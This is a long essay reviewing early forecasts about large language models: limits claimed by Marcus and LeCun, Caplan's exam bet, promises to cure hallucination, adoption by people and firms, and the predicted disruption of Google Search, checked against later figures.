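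In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus wrote that he would "absolutely raise the same concerns". He later told Communications of the ACM that his original "hitting a wall" essay had been about why scaling wouldn't produce artificial general intelligence, and in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) wrote that "pure scaling" had failed to produce it. This claim is narrower than "hitting a wall", though the original essay does support it.

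The word "pure" also makes the forecast a weaker guide to what would happen, because progress by hybrid systems doesn't count against it. Marcus counts AlphaGo, the Go program that pairs neural networks with a classical search method, as a hybrid. A chatbot that writes and runs a program to do a calculation is arguably a hybrid too, so he could take some of the progress since 2022 as support for his advice. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus judged his technical predictions largely correct but said he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding.

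### LeCun's off-ramp

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, was Meta's chief AI scientist when he posted *On the highway towards Human-Level AI, Large Language Model is an off-ramp* (LeCun, 2023) on 4 February 2023. Companies were paying people to curate training data and rate chatbots' answers. At Northeastern University in May, LeCun called this work "doomed to failure in the long-run", according to Northeastern Global News' *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?* He thought a few thousand raters could never cover all human knowledge, and that the job would take millions of vetted volunteers, as Wikipedia does.

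A listener's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), record his prediction from the same visit that in five years "no one in their right mind will use" language models. They also list writing and programming as good uses for the models and record his view that software engineering would be revolutionised. LeCun expected the models to be useful until something better replaced them.

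LeCun also made a mathematical argument, which the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces from his tweets. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1% chance. LeCun wrote that training can reduce *e* but can't eliminate the problem.

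LeCun's arithmetic is right, but he assumes that *e* stays the same throughout the answer and that no error can be undone. A model that writes a false step may notice and correct it a few lines later. Under LeCun's definition, a mistake that can still be corrected doesn't count toward *e*, so nobody can estimate *e* by counting a model's visible mistakes. The AI systems that reached olympiad gold in July 2025 had to write proofs, which one bad step can ruin. If a solution and its working run to 10,000 tokens, *e* must be below about one in 14,000 for the model to have a better than even chance of success. Either fatal errors had become that rare or the models were repairing many of their mistakes.

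LeCun explained his position in an interview that same month, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said he had called language models a dead end only as a route to human-level AI, and that everybody now used them for something. He treated mathematics, and perhaps programming, as special cases in which people write their thinking down. He argued that most human thought uses a mental model of the world, which language models lack. When the interviewer asked whether they would ever reach human intelligence, he replied that something would, but "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". This makes his claim hard to refute, because he can say that any system that succeeds is no longer a language model.

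LeCun still held this view in April 2026, when he said in a lecture that current systems were "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). By then he was executive chairman of AMI Labs, which had raised over $1 billion to build an alternative, so he had a financial interest in being right. His off-ramp claim can't be judged yet. His prediction that sensible people would abandon the models by May 2028 looks poor so far.

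### Caplan's exam bet

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made the clearest of the three predictions. After ChatGPT earned a D on his autumn 2022 labour economics midterm, he bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, in January 2023 that AI would not master his exams. Under the terms in *AI Bet!*, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Barnett wins $500 if it earns an A or A- on at least five. Barnett can appeal to another economist if he thinks an exam or its grading was unfair.

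Caplan argued from base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. He also had a good betting record, which The Guardian used as a headline in 2023: *This economist won every bet he made on the future*.

GPT-4 came out less than two months after Caplan announced the bet. A reader gave it the same midterm, and Caplan graded its answers 73 out of 100, an A and the equivalent of the fourth-highest score in the class. He had expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He wondered whether his blog post containing the answers had entered the model's training data. To test this, he gave GPT-4 an exam from a new course with no earlier exams, and he reported in *GPT-4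 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it got 74 out of 90, the top score.

Caplan didn't concede, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That estimate is reasonable if the exam results are independent, since a model with a 90% chance of an A on each of six exams gets at least five As about 89% of the time, which leaves Caplan an 11% chance. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, also gave GPT-4 an A but wasn't yet sure that it would win the bet. In early 2025, users of the prediction market Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance, according to a list of related questions on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2026?* The bet can't be settled yet, but Caplan's forecast of the pace of progress proved wrong within three months.

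When Caplan announced the bet, one reader noticed that someone who always applies his base rate will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every technology that changes the world. Caplan had also used a statistic about the impact of new technologies to predict what a model would be able to do. New technologies often disappoint because they cost too much or because nobody reorganises work around them, and neither problem stops a program from passing an economics exam. The improvement from one model to the next was better evidence of whether a model would pass. GPT-4's A is weak evidence of whether AI will live up to its economic promises.

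### Promises to cure hallucination

When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke at a university in Delhi in June 2023, Ganesh Bagler, a professor there, asked what he would do about hallucinations. Altman answered that OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years" and that "at that point we won't still talk about these", according to O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will...* Basheer (2023), in *We Will Fix the Hallucination Problem*, quotes a bolder promise: "We will fix the hallucination problem; may take a year or two." O'Brien quotes the answer at greater length, so it is fairer to judge Altman on the promise of improvement than of a complete fix.

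Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the chatbot company Inflection, went further the same month and predicted that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. Marcus recalls that in 2023 Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, offered to bet any amount that hallucinations would go away in three months, then declined when Marcus proposed $100,000. The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) gives only Marcus's account of this exchange. In April 2024, slightly after the early predictions, a former Google researcher said in Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024) that hallucinations would be solvable within a year.

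O'Brien also interviewed people who doubted that false answers could be eliminated. "This isn't fixable," said Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who argued that models only produce plausible strings of words and are right by chance. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, expected "some rate" of error from any system that predicts the next word. Shane Orlick, who ran the marketing-text company Jasper, may have made the most accurate forecast. He didn't know whether the models would ever be perfect but thought they would probably keep getting better.

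Altman's two-year period ended in June 2025. Around then, he said that people trusted ChatGPT a lot even though "AI hallucinates", and that it should be technology "that you don't trust that much", as quoted in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman makes shocking claims, asks users not to trust* (2025). Traders on the Manifold question *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* put the chance at 8%. Suleyman's prediction and the one in Fortune were wrong. Altman was wrong that people would stop talking about hallucinations, but whether he was right about the improvement depends on how it is measured.

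### Why the error rate depends on the test

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, compares the models to students facing a hard exam. Training and testing both reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and the model would score higher by answering "I don't know". Developers who compete on tests without this penalty therefore end up with models that state guesses as fact.

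OpenAI illustrated this with two of its models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Both models reason at length before answering. The last two rows below are calculated from the first three.

| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini | GPT-5 Thinking Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 76% | 54% |
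| Wrong, as a share of questions it did not get right | 99% | 33% |

The older model, o4-mini, ranks slightly higher on right answers, although it gives nearly three times as many false ones. The newer model's "hallucination rate" could be 26%, 54% or 33%, depending on the definition. None of these figures measures how often the models give false answers in everyday use, because SimpleQA was designed to include questions that existing models got wrong. A test of whether a model can summarise a page it is given would produce much lower rates.

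Web search greatly improves accuracy on this kind of test. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly without search, while a version with search answered 90% correctly. These questions suit a search engine because each has a short, published answer. Search helps less when the sources are wrong or the answer requires judgement.

Reasoning before answering has had mixed effects. It can help a model catch a mistake in a proof, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about public figures, the company's reasoning model o1 hallucinated on 16% of questions, while the newer o3 did so on 33% and o4-mini on 48%. OpenAI attributed o3's result to its making more claims overall, both correct and false.

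The trend was therefore less smooth than it looked to people who extrapolated from it. Two months before OpenAI published the figures for o3, Nielsen (2025), in *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, expected rates to keep falling as models grew. Even if the decline were steady, an error rate that started at 20% and halved every year would still be above 1% after four years. And if people ask three times as many questions while the rate halves, they receive 50% more false answers.

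The pessimists had the opposite problem, because errors that can't be eliminated may still become rare. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki accepts that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs but denies that this explains the errors people meet in practice. In September 2025, LeCun was still telling an audience that the models "cannot be made factual", according to PPC Land. This is probably true if "factual" means never making a mistake, but his own formula allows the error rate to fall substantially.

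The acceptable rate of false answers depends on the work. Orlick told O'Brien that Jasper's marketing customers got ideas from hallucinations, while Bender warned that the remaining errors would probably be obscure ones that readers struggle to notice. False references are one example. Willison (2025), writing on a blog that tracks such AI mistakes, recorded that the Australian government received a consultants' report with faulty citations in July 2025 and that a corrected version replaced it twelve weeks later.

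## How many people and firms would use the models

Hundreds of millions of people used chatbots even though they kept giving false answers. OpenAI had expected far less interest. The most precise outside forecast, made in the summer of 2023, was close to correct about how many Americans would use generative AI by 2025. Firms adopted it more slowly, though estimates of their adoption vary widely depending on the survey question.

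### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI nearly abandoned ChatGPT before its release. According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), early testers didn't know what to talk to it about. The company then tried to build specialised chatbots for professionals but lacked the right data to train them. It returned to the general chatbot almost in desperation. Its president, Greg Brockman, was among the doubters.

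Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to The Atlantic (quoted in Willison 2023). ChatGPT passed a million users in five days, more than ten times that guess. In January 2023, Altman said he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything".

These are mostly recollections from after the event, and they may exaggerate the surprise because an unexpected success makes a better story. But they are consistent with how OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) recounts that the company announced it with a blog post and a single tweet from Altman, and called it a "low-key research preview". Many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch.

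In a later interview that Willison (2025) quotes, Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said employees had spent so much time with the models that they forgot how surprising outsiders would find them. Her colleague John Schulman had expected a following but not mainstream popularity. Knowing about unreleased models may have helped company leaders predict test scores, but in this case it did little to help them predict the public's reaction and may even have misled them.

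OpenAI also seems to have underestimated its revenue after the launch. Documents that Kahn saw in January 2023 projected revenue of $200 million for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024. By the end of 2025, annualised revenue was about $20 billion. The 2024 projection was therefore much too low, unless revenue grew almost twentyfold in a single year.

### A hundred million users in two months

On 1 February 2023 analysts at the Swiss bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January. They used figures from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), Similarweb counted an average of about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than double the December level.

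The figure of 100 million monthly users depends on how often people came back, as well as on Similarweb's estimate of traffic. Thirteen million visitors a day for 31 days makes about 400 million visits, counting each person once a day. That is 100 million users if the average user came on four days that month, but only 50 million if the average was eight days.

UBS analysts wrote only that "we cannot recall a faster ramp in a consumer internet app" (quoted in Similarweb's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*). Many reports turned this into a claim that ChatGPT had grown faster than any app in history. Korzekwa (2023) checked that claim for AI Impacts in *How popular is ChatGPT?* and found that the mobile game Pokémon GO had reached 100 million downloads in 27 days in 2016. ChatGPT took 61 days to reach 100 million users. The comparison isn't exact, because downloads are easier to accumulate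 than monthly users. Korzekwa concluded that ChatGPT was an outlier but not the outright record holder.

Gergely writes in *Inside OpenAI* that OpenAI's Altman announced 100 million weekly ChatGPT users on 6 November 2023. Weekly users are also monthly users, so by that date at the latest, ChatGPT had reached the monthly audience that UBS had estimated for January.

### The passing fad

Some people thought ChatGPT was a novelty that would soon wear off. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) wrote that its growth was "dashing thoughts that it would fizzle out". But rapid growth was weak evidence against a fad, because fads grow rapidly too. Pokémon GO had spread even faster, and the craze for it cooled within months. Data on whether people kept using ChatGPT would have been better evidence.

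The idea that ChatGPT was a fad returned in the summer of 2023, when traffic to its website dipped. Part of the fall was probably seasonal, because many schools and universities were on holiday, and a few months of website visits weren't enough to tell a seasonal dip from a lasting decline. Altman's figure in November made a collapse look unlikely, and use has since grown about twelvefold. People who called ChatGPT a fad rarely said how far its use would fall or by when, but they were wrong in any ordinary sense of the word.

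### A forecast for the United States

Insider Intelligence, a market research company now called EMARKETER, published its first forecast of generative AI use that same summer. *ChatGPT Usage to Grow Nearly 900% in 2023* (2023) gives dates, numbers and a definition of a user, which few early predictions about adoption did. It defines a user as an internet user of any age who enters a prompt into a generative AI system at least once a month, on any device.

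EMARKETER expected the number of ChatGPT users in the United States to rise from 6.3 million in 2022 to 61.5 million in 2023. For generative AI as a whole, it forecast 77.8 million US users in 2023 and more than 100 million in 2024. By 2025, it expected 25.5% of the US population to use ChatGPT and 34.0%, or about 116 million people, to use any generative AI. It predicted that growth would continue but slow each year. The company expected people to adopt chatbots because using them requires only ordinary language, and it named regulation as the main uncertainty.

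Two surveys from late 2025 allow a rough comparison with Insider Intelligence's forecast, though neither measured the same thing. S&P Global's *Adoption of generative AI tools is skyrocketing in the US* (2025) reports that 46% of American adults with internet access used a generative AI tool, from a sample of 2,500. In Forrester's *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026*, 38% of online adults said they had used one. The forecast was 12 points below the first result and four points below the second. Both surveys left out children and people who are offline, and Forrester counted anyone who had ever used the technology.

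The table below converts both results to a share of the whole population. It assumes that adults make up 78% of Americans and that 95% of them are online. The last two rows also assume that 80% of the adults who reported using generative AI use it monthly, and that a third of people under 18 use it monthly. Those two figures are guesses, included only to show how much they affect the share.

| What the percentage describes | S&P Global | Forrester |
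|---|---|---|
| Online adults, as reported | 46% | 38% |
| All adults | 44% | 36% |
| Whole population, with no users under 18 | 34% | 28% |
| The same, counting only monthly users | 27% | 23% |
| The same, adding a third of people under 18 | 35% | 30% |

On these assumptions, the forecast of 34.0% was about right or slightly too high. If everyone who reported using generative AI did so monthly, the S&P Global figure with children included would rise to 41%, and the forecast would be too low. Comparing 34% with 46% directly would make the forecast look badly wrong. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the forecast was right to within several percentage points.

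The two surveys also differ by eight points, far more than S&P Global's stated margin of error of 1.9 points. Forrester asked whether people had *ever* used generative AI, which should have produced the higher figure, but its figure was lower. The difference probably comes from the samples or the wording. Some people may also use generative AI without knowing it, since companies have built it into search engines and other familiar products.

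The forecast for ChatGPT alone was also close. S&P Global found that 73% of generative AI users had used ChatGPT, and Insider Intelligence had predicted 75.2% for 2025. Applying the same conversion and counting all adult users as monthly users gives about 25% of the population, compared with a forecast of 25.5%.

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* suggests that ChatGPT may have done better than that. It estimates that 10% of Americans used ChatGPT weekly within two years of the launch, and 30% about six months later. Epoch AI multiplied OpenAI's worldwide user total by the American share of website visits to get these figures. The result is sensitive to the inputs, and the 500 million users and 15.7% American share given elsewhere on the page would give 23% of the population. The method also assumes that American users visit as often as users elsewhere. Even if only 23% of Americans used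 ChatGPT weekly, more than 25.5% probably used it monthly.

Growth slowed less than Insider Intelligence had expected. It forecast, in effect, that the number of American users would rise by about half between 2023 and 2025. In S&P Global's surveys, the share of online adults who were users nearly doubled in less time, from 24% in early 2024 to 33% that autumn and 46% in late 2025. Insider Intelligence may have started with a somewhat high estimate and then underestimated growth, so that the errors partly cancelled out by 2025. It also expected the gap between men and women to narrow only "somewhat" from about two to one, but by late 2025 half of ChatGPT's users in S&P Global's survey were women.

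A forecaster who extrapolated from older technologies would have done much worse. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the adoption of electricity, telephones, microwaves and other household technologies, which have spread increasingly quickly over the past century. If ChatGPT had followed that trend, extended to 2022, it would have taken about eight years to reach 10% of Americans and ten and a half to reach 30%. But most of those technologies required a household to buy a machine or wait for a connection. ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned, so the trend for free websites and apps was a better guide.

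How often people use the models is harder to establish. Epoch AI cites Pew Research Center surveys in which reported frequency hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, and a June 2025 Gallup poll in which 19% reported using AI at least a few times a week, up from 11% in 2023. Forrester found that 62% of users worldwide used generative AI weekly and 24% daily. Insider Intelligence's definition of a user doesn't distinguish between people who use a chatbot once a month and people who use one all day.

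### A billion users, seven months late

OpenAI had become too optimistic by 2025. It had planned for ChatGPT to reach a billion weekly users by the end of that year (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*). ChatGPT had 900 million in February 2026 (Search Engine Land) and was still just short of a billion at the end of July. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* summarises reporting by The Information that growth had slowed in autumn 2025, after users reacted badly to GPT-5 and competition increased. By then, Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users.

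On 31 July 2026 OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users. This total covered all its products, including its programming tool Codex, according to AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In June, Reuters' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (2026) had reported a separate estimate, by the research firm Sensor Tower, that a billion people opened the ChatGPT app at least once in May.

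By 29 September OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). In early November Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, gave the same figure and said it had risen from one billion in "just the last two months", as quoted in Schwartz's *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026). Either growth paused in October or Fry was using an older number.

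The true number of people is probably lower. OpenAI acknowledges in a study that someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. But duplicates would have to make up a sixth of the total to bring the number of people below a billion.

Few of these users pay. Epoch AI's figures show 6 million paying users out of 110 million in January 2024 and 20 million out of 500 million in April 2025, a fall from about 5% to 4%. The share had doubled to about 8% of weekly users by December 2026, when DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, put the number of paying users above 100 million.

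### What firms reported

Insider Intelligence had expected workplace use to drive much of the growth. One of its analysts predicted in July 2023 that "a huge number of workers" would soon be using AI tools, which is too vague to score. But EMARKETER's *How generative AI is transforming the workplace* forecast that the share of American internet users who entered a prompt at work at least once a month would rise from 14.8% in 2023 to 26.6% in 2025.

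The same page gives 77.8 million users as 25.6% of internet users, which implies about 304 million internet users. The forecast for 2025 therefore comes to roughly 80 million people, or about half of all Americans with jobs. That looks too high compared with the business surveys, and Forrester found that personal uses were more common than professional ones. But the forecast is hard to rule out, because some employees use chatbots without telling their employers. Insider Intelligence may have been right about the total number of users but overestimated the share who would use the models for work.

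The longest series on American firms comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% of firms had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, rising to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in "any business function" instead. Measured use jumped to about 18%, though few firms had changed what they were doing.

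The old wording left out much of what people do with chatbots. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the wording was meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argues that the wording also missed finance, sales and customer service, and that a software company might not know whether it produced "goods". Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software and publishes its own higher adoption figures, but the criticism is reasonable.

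Both wordings cover more than language models. They list machine learning and voice recognition as examples, so a shop that forecasts demand with an older program can answer yes.

The share of firms using AI also understates the share of workers employed at those firms, because most firms are small. For example, if nine shops have five employees each, a factory has 105, and only the factory uses AI, the adoption rate is 10% of firms but 70% of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that in the Census Bureau's data, the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32% of employment.

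| Firms counted as using AI | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, to produce goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| US firms, to produce goods or services | Late 2025 | About 10% |
| US firms, in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US firms, in any business function | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
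| US firms with 250 or more employees, in any function | October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Firms in four countries, according to their executives | Published February 2026 | 69% |

The 24.6% figure comes from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of Census Bureau data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The chart starts at 17.3% in November 2025, and the wording stayed the same between that reading and the 24.6% one, so the rise is real growth. The 69% comes from *Firm Data on AI* by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), who surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The choice of firms and the wording of the question probably account for most of the gap between 18% and 69%, which is far too wide for differences between countries to explain.

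The change of wording also made a prediction of decline out of date. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies", which showed the share using AI slipping from around 14% to 12% over the summer. Willison (2026) redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, and under the new wording the share rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. As with ChatGPT's traffic in 2023, a short dip had looked like the start of a trend. The series may break again, because since 19 October the Bureau has asked firms about "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.

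Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well over six months. Fortune's *How many companies are using AI, really?* (2024) reports that 5.4% of firms used AI in February 2024 and that firms' plans implied 6.6% would by early autumn. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports a later rise of 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, over the year before the question changed, which implies a starting point of about 5.7%. So the plans for 2024 were probably about a point too high. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI by the middle of the year, and about that many did. Plans at the end of 2025 implied that 22% would use it within six months. Use was between 17% and 20% up to May 2026 but had passed 22% by October.

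### Why people moved faster than firms

A person can start using a chatbot in a minute, for free and without permission, but a firm that wants to build a model into its work has to choose a supplier, connect the model to its records, train staff and decide who answers for mistakes. Epoch AI expects that limited knowledge of how to use the systems and the need for new investment and reorganisation will slow adoption. OpenAI had a similar problem before it released ChatGPT. Its specialised chatbots for professionals failed because they lacked data, while its general chatbot didn't require anyone to change how they worked.

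False answers are also a bigger problem for firms than for individuals. Someone can ignore a poor recipe, but a company that uses a model to process 10,000 invoices a month with an error rate of 1% gets 100 of them wrong, and someone may have to check all 10,000 to find them.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, with sales among the most common. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Much of what counts as adoption by firms may therefore be individual employees using a chatbot for their own tasks.

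## The end of Google Search

Many expected chatbots to take users from Google early on, because people so often go online to look things up. The best-known forecast came from Paul Buchheit, the former Google engineer who created Gmail. On 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's release, he wrote on Twitter that Google "may be only a year or two away from total disruption". ChatGPT now has more than a billion users, but Google reports more searches than ever. Buchheit predicted how search would change much more accurately than he predicted the effect on Google.

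### Buchheit's three claims

*Gmail creator predicts A.I. bots like ChatGPT will destroy search engines* (Hearing, 2023) quotes the posts, which contain three claims. The first is that AI would "eliminate" the results page, the list of links and advertisements where Google makes most of its money. The second is that even if Google's models caught up, the company couldn't fully adopt AI without destroying the most valuable part of its business. The third is that the disruption would happen by about December 2024.

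Buchheit also predicted that an AI in the browser's address bar would replace the results page. It would complete a person's question as they typed and give the best answer, which might be a link to a website or product. The AI would use the old search engine in the background to gather pages and then summarise them, as a human researcher would, but instantly. He compared Google to the yellow pages, the printed business directories that Google had replaced.

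The words "may be" meant that Buchheit wouldn't strictly be wrong if nothing happened. Fortune's headline for Hearing's article omitted them and presented him as predicting that chatbots "will destroy search engines within 2 years". Hearing thought the predictions were already starting to come true, two months after he made them. She cited Google, which had reportedly declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and had more than 20 AI projects under way, and Microsoft, which was going to build ChatGPT into its search engine, Bing. This was evidence of what companies were doing, not of people searching less.

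### More cautious forecasts from the same winter

Other commentators expected a smaller effect. *ChatGPT gained 1 million users in under a week* (Mollman, 2022) describes how Mollman asked both Google and ChatGPT about Bakugan, a toy his son wanted. Google returned ads and links suited to people who already knew what it was, while ChatGPT explained it in a paragraph. But ChatGPT couldn't search the internet at the time, so it couldn't answer questions such as whether it was snowing in New York. Mollman concluded that people would sometimes prefer its answers and that this "could dent" the use of search engines. He also quoted the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who said that ChatGPT was "not going to replace search" but that even 5% of Google's market share would be a huge number. Kantrowitz didn't expect Google to lag behind for long.

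The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng gave the most careful account of the obstacles. Ng (2023) explained in *Do Large Language Models Threaten Google?* that GPT-3 stores what it has learned in about 350 gigabytes. That is more than twice the size of Wikipedia, but the internet holds 5 billion gigabytes by some estimates. A model that relies on its own memory therefore can't answer many questions that a search engine can, and it may confidently give a false answer. Ng saw more promise in retrieval-augmented generation, where a program finds relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. Buchheit had described much the same design.

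Buchheit thought AI answers would ruin Google's advertising business, while Ng saw advertising as a problem Google had to solve, asking where the ads would go if a search engine returned a single piece of text. Ng thought Bing or a start-up might move faster because it had less to lose. But Google also had strong defences. Its Chrome browser and Android phones sent people to its search engine, and its advertising system earned so much per user that Google could outbid rivals to be the default search engine in other companies' browsers.

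Microsoft did move first, launching a new version of Bing in February 2023 that used the technology behind ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced a "new day in search" (Marketplace, 2025). Later that year he testified at Google's antitrust trial that Bing had about 3% of the search market after more than a decade of effort, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索查询量已达谷歌20%* (2026), which summarises a report by The Verge. Schwartz reports that Kantrowitz put Bing's share at 5% in November 2026. The two figures may not come from the same measurements, but if they do, Bing gained only about two percentage points in three years.

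The start-ups with less to lose haven't done much better against Google. According to Fortune, Perplexity, which built its business on AI search, was handling close to a billion queries a month when ChatGPT had about 780 million weekly users. Google handles that many queries in about two hours, if an outside estimate of 13.7 billion searches a day is right.

### What had happened by the deadline

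Google's position was almost unchanged at the end of Buchheit's two years. Marketplace reported in January 2025 that Google had about 90% of the global search market, the same as before ChatGPT. OpenAI had only just entered the market. *ChatGPT releases a search engine* (Confino, 2024) described its new search product on 2 November 2024, a month before the two years were up.

Google's share can stay at 90% even as it loses users to chatbots, because market shares of this kind usually compare search engines only with one another. Someone who stops using Google and asks ChatGPT instead is no longer counted. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT's Search Marketing Share vs Google* (2024) reports an estimate by the marketing analyst Rand Fishkin that includes chatbots and other sites where people search. He estimated that in October 2024 Google had 83.54%, YouTube (which Google also owns) 6.79%,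 ChatGPT 4.33% and Bing 1.97%. Fishkin counted every request to a chatbot as a search, including requests to write an email, which makes ChatGPT's share too high. He also left out mobile apps, which could make it too high or too low.

Even by this generous count, ChatGPT's share was below the 5% that Kantrowitz had said was possible. Buchheit's date for "total disruption" was wrong in any ordinary sense of the phrase.

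### Gartner's 25%

In February 2024, just after the period of the early predictions, the research and advisory company Gartner (2024) predicted that "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" by 2026. It expected chatbots to become "substitute answer engines" for questions that people had previously typed into a search engine. Gartner didn't define "traditional" or say which year the drop should be measured from.

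Search Engine Journal published seven objections soon afterwards, several of which have aged badly. One was that generative AI was too unreliable for wide use within two years, citing a Microsoft chatbot that had recently demanded to be worshipped. Another was that people didn't trust chatbots, based on a Gartner survey in which only 8% of customers had used one the last time they contacted customer service. But those were mostly company help bots, and disliking them was a poor guide to how people would feel about ChatGPT. The article also argued that AI answers were too expensive to replace ordinary search, since Google had said an AI chat cost ten times as much as a search. Google now gives AI answers to enormous numbers of people anyway.

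The best objection was that Gartner had assumed search engines would stay the same while chatbots improved. Google did change, and its searches increased. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives revenue from "Google Search and other" as $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12% more than a year earlier. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said the number of queries was growing at its fastest rate in five years.

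Pichai gave neither the growth rate nor the total, as Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *Alphabet says AI investments push Search query growth to fastest pace*, so outsiders can't check the claim directly. Alphabet's regulatory filing offers some support. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that ad clicks rose 8% from a year before and that advertisers paid 4% more per click. Together, these increases come to about 12%, which matches the growth in revenue. Clicks would be unlikely to rise that much if many people had abandoned the search engine.

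Gartner's forecast was therefore wrong. Google has about 90% of the market, so if its searches hold steady, the total can fall by only about 10% even if every other search engine disappears. Gartner could reply that a search answered by AI is no longer "traditional", and Alphabet doesn't publish separate figures that would settle this. But Gartner was warning marketers that people would leave search engines for chatbots, and the growth in ad clicks counts against that.

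### A fifth of Google's searches

Kantrowitz interviewed OpenAI's Adam Fry for the publication he runs, Big Technology, in November 2026, nearly four years after saying that chatbots wouldn't replace search. Fry said that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" were about one fifth of Google's volume. A year earlier, Indig (2025) had reported that OpenAI claimed a search share of about 10%. If OpenAI counted the same way both times, its share had doubled.

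Reports differ on what Fry counted as a search. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google's* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes him defining it as anything a person would traditionally have used a search engine for. Schwartz reports him saying that a search is any question for which ChatGPT looks on the web. 凤凰网 adds that he excluded requests to define a word, which would count under the definition Ehsan quotes because many people used to look up definitions on Google. ChatGPT also often searches the web when the user hasn't asked it to. Fry did not give a figure for Google's searches or specify a region or period, and outside estimates vary widely.

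| Estimate | ChatGPT requests counted | Volume compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Fishkin, October 2024 | All, on the web only | 5% |
| Ahrefs, using ChatGPT figures from July 2025 | All | 18% |
| Ahrefs, February 2026 | Those like traditional searches | 12% |
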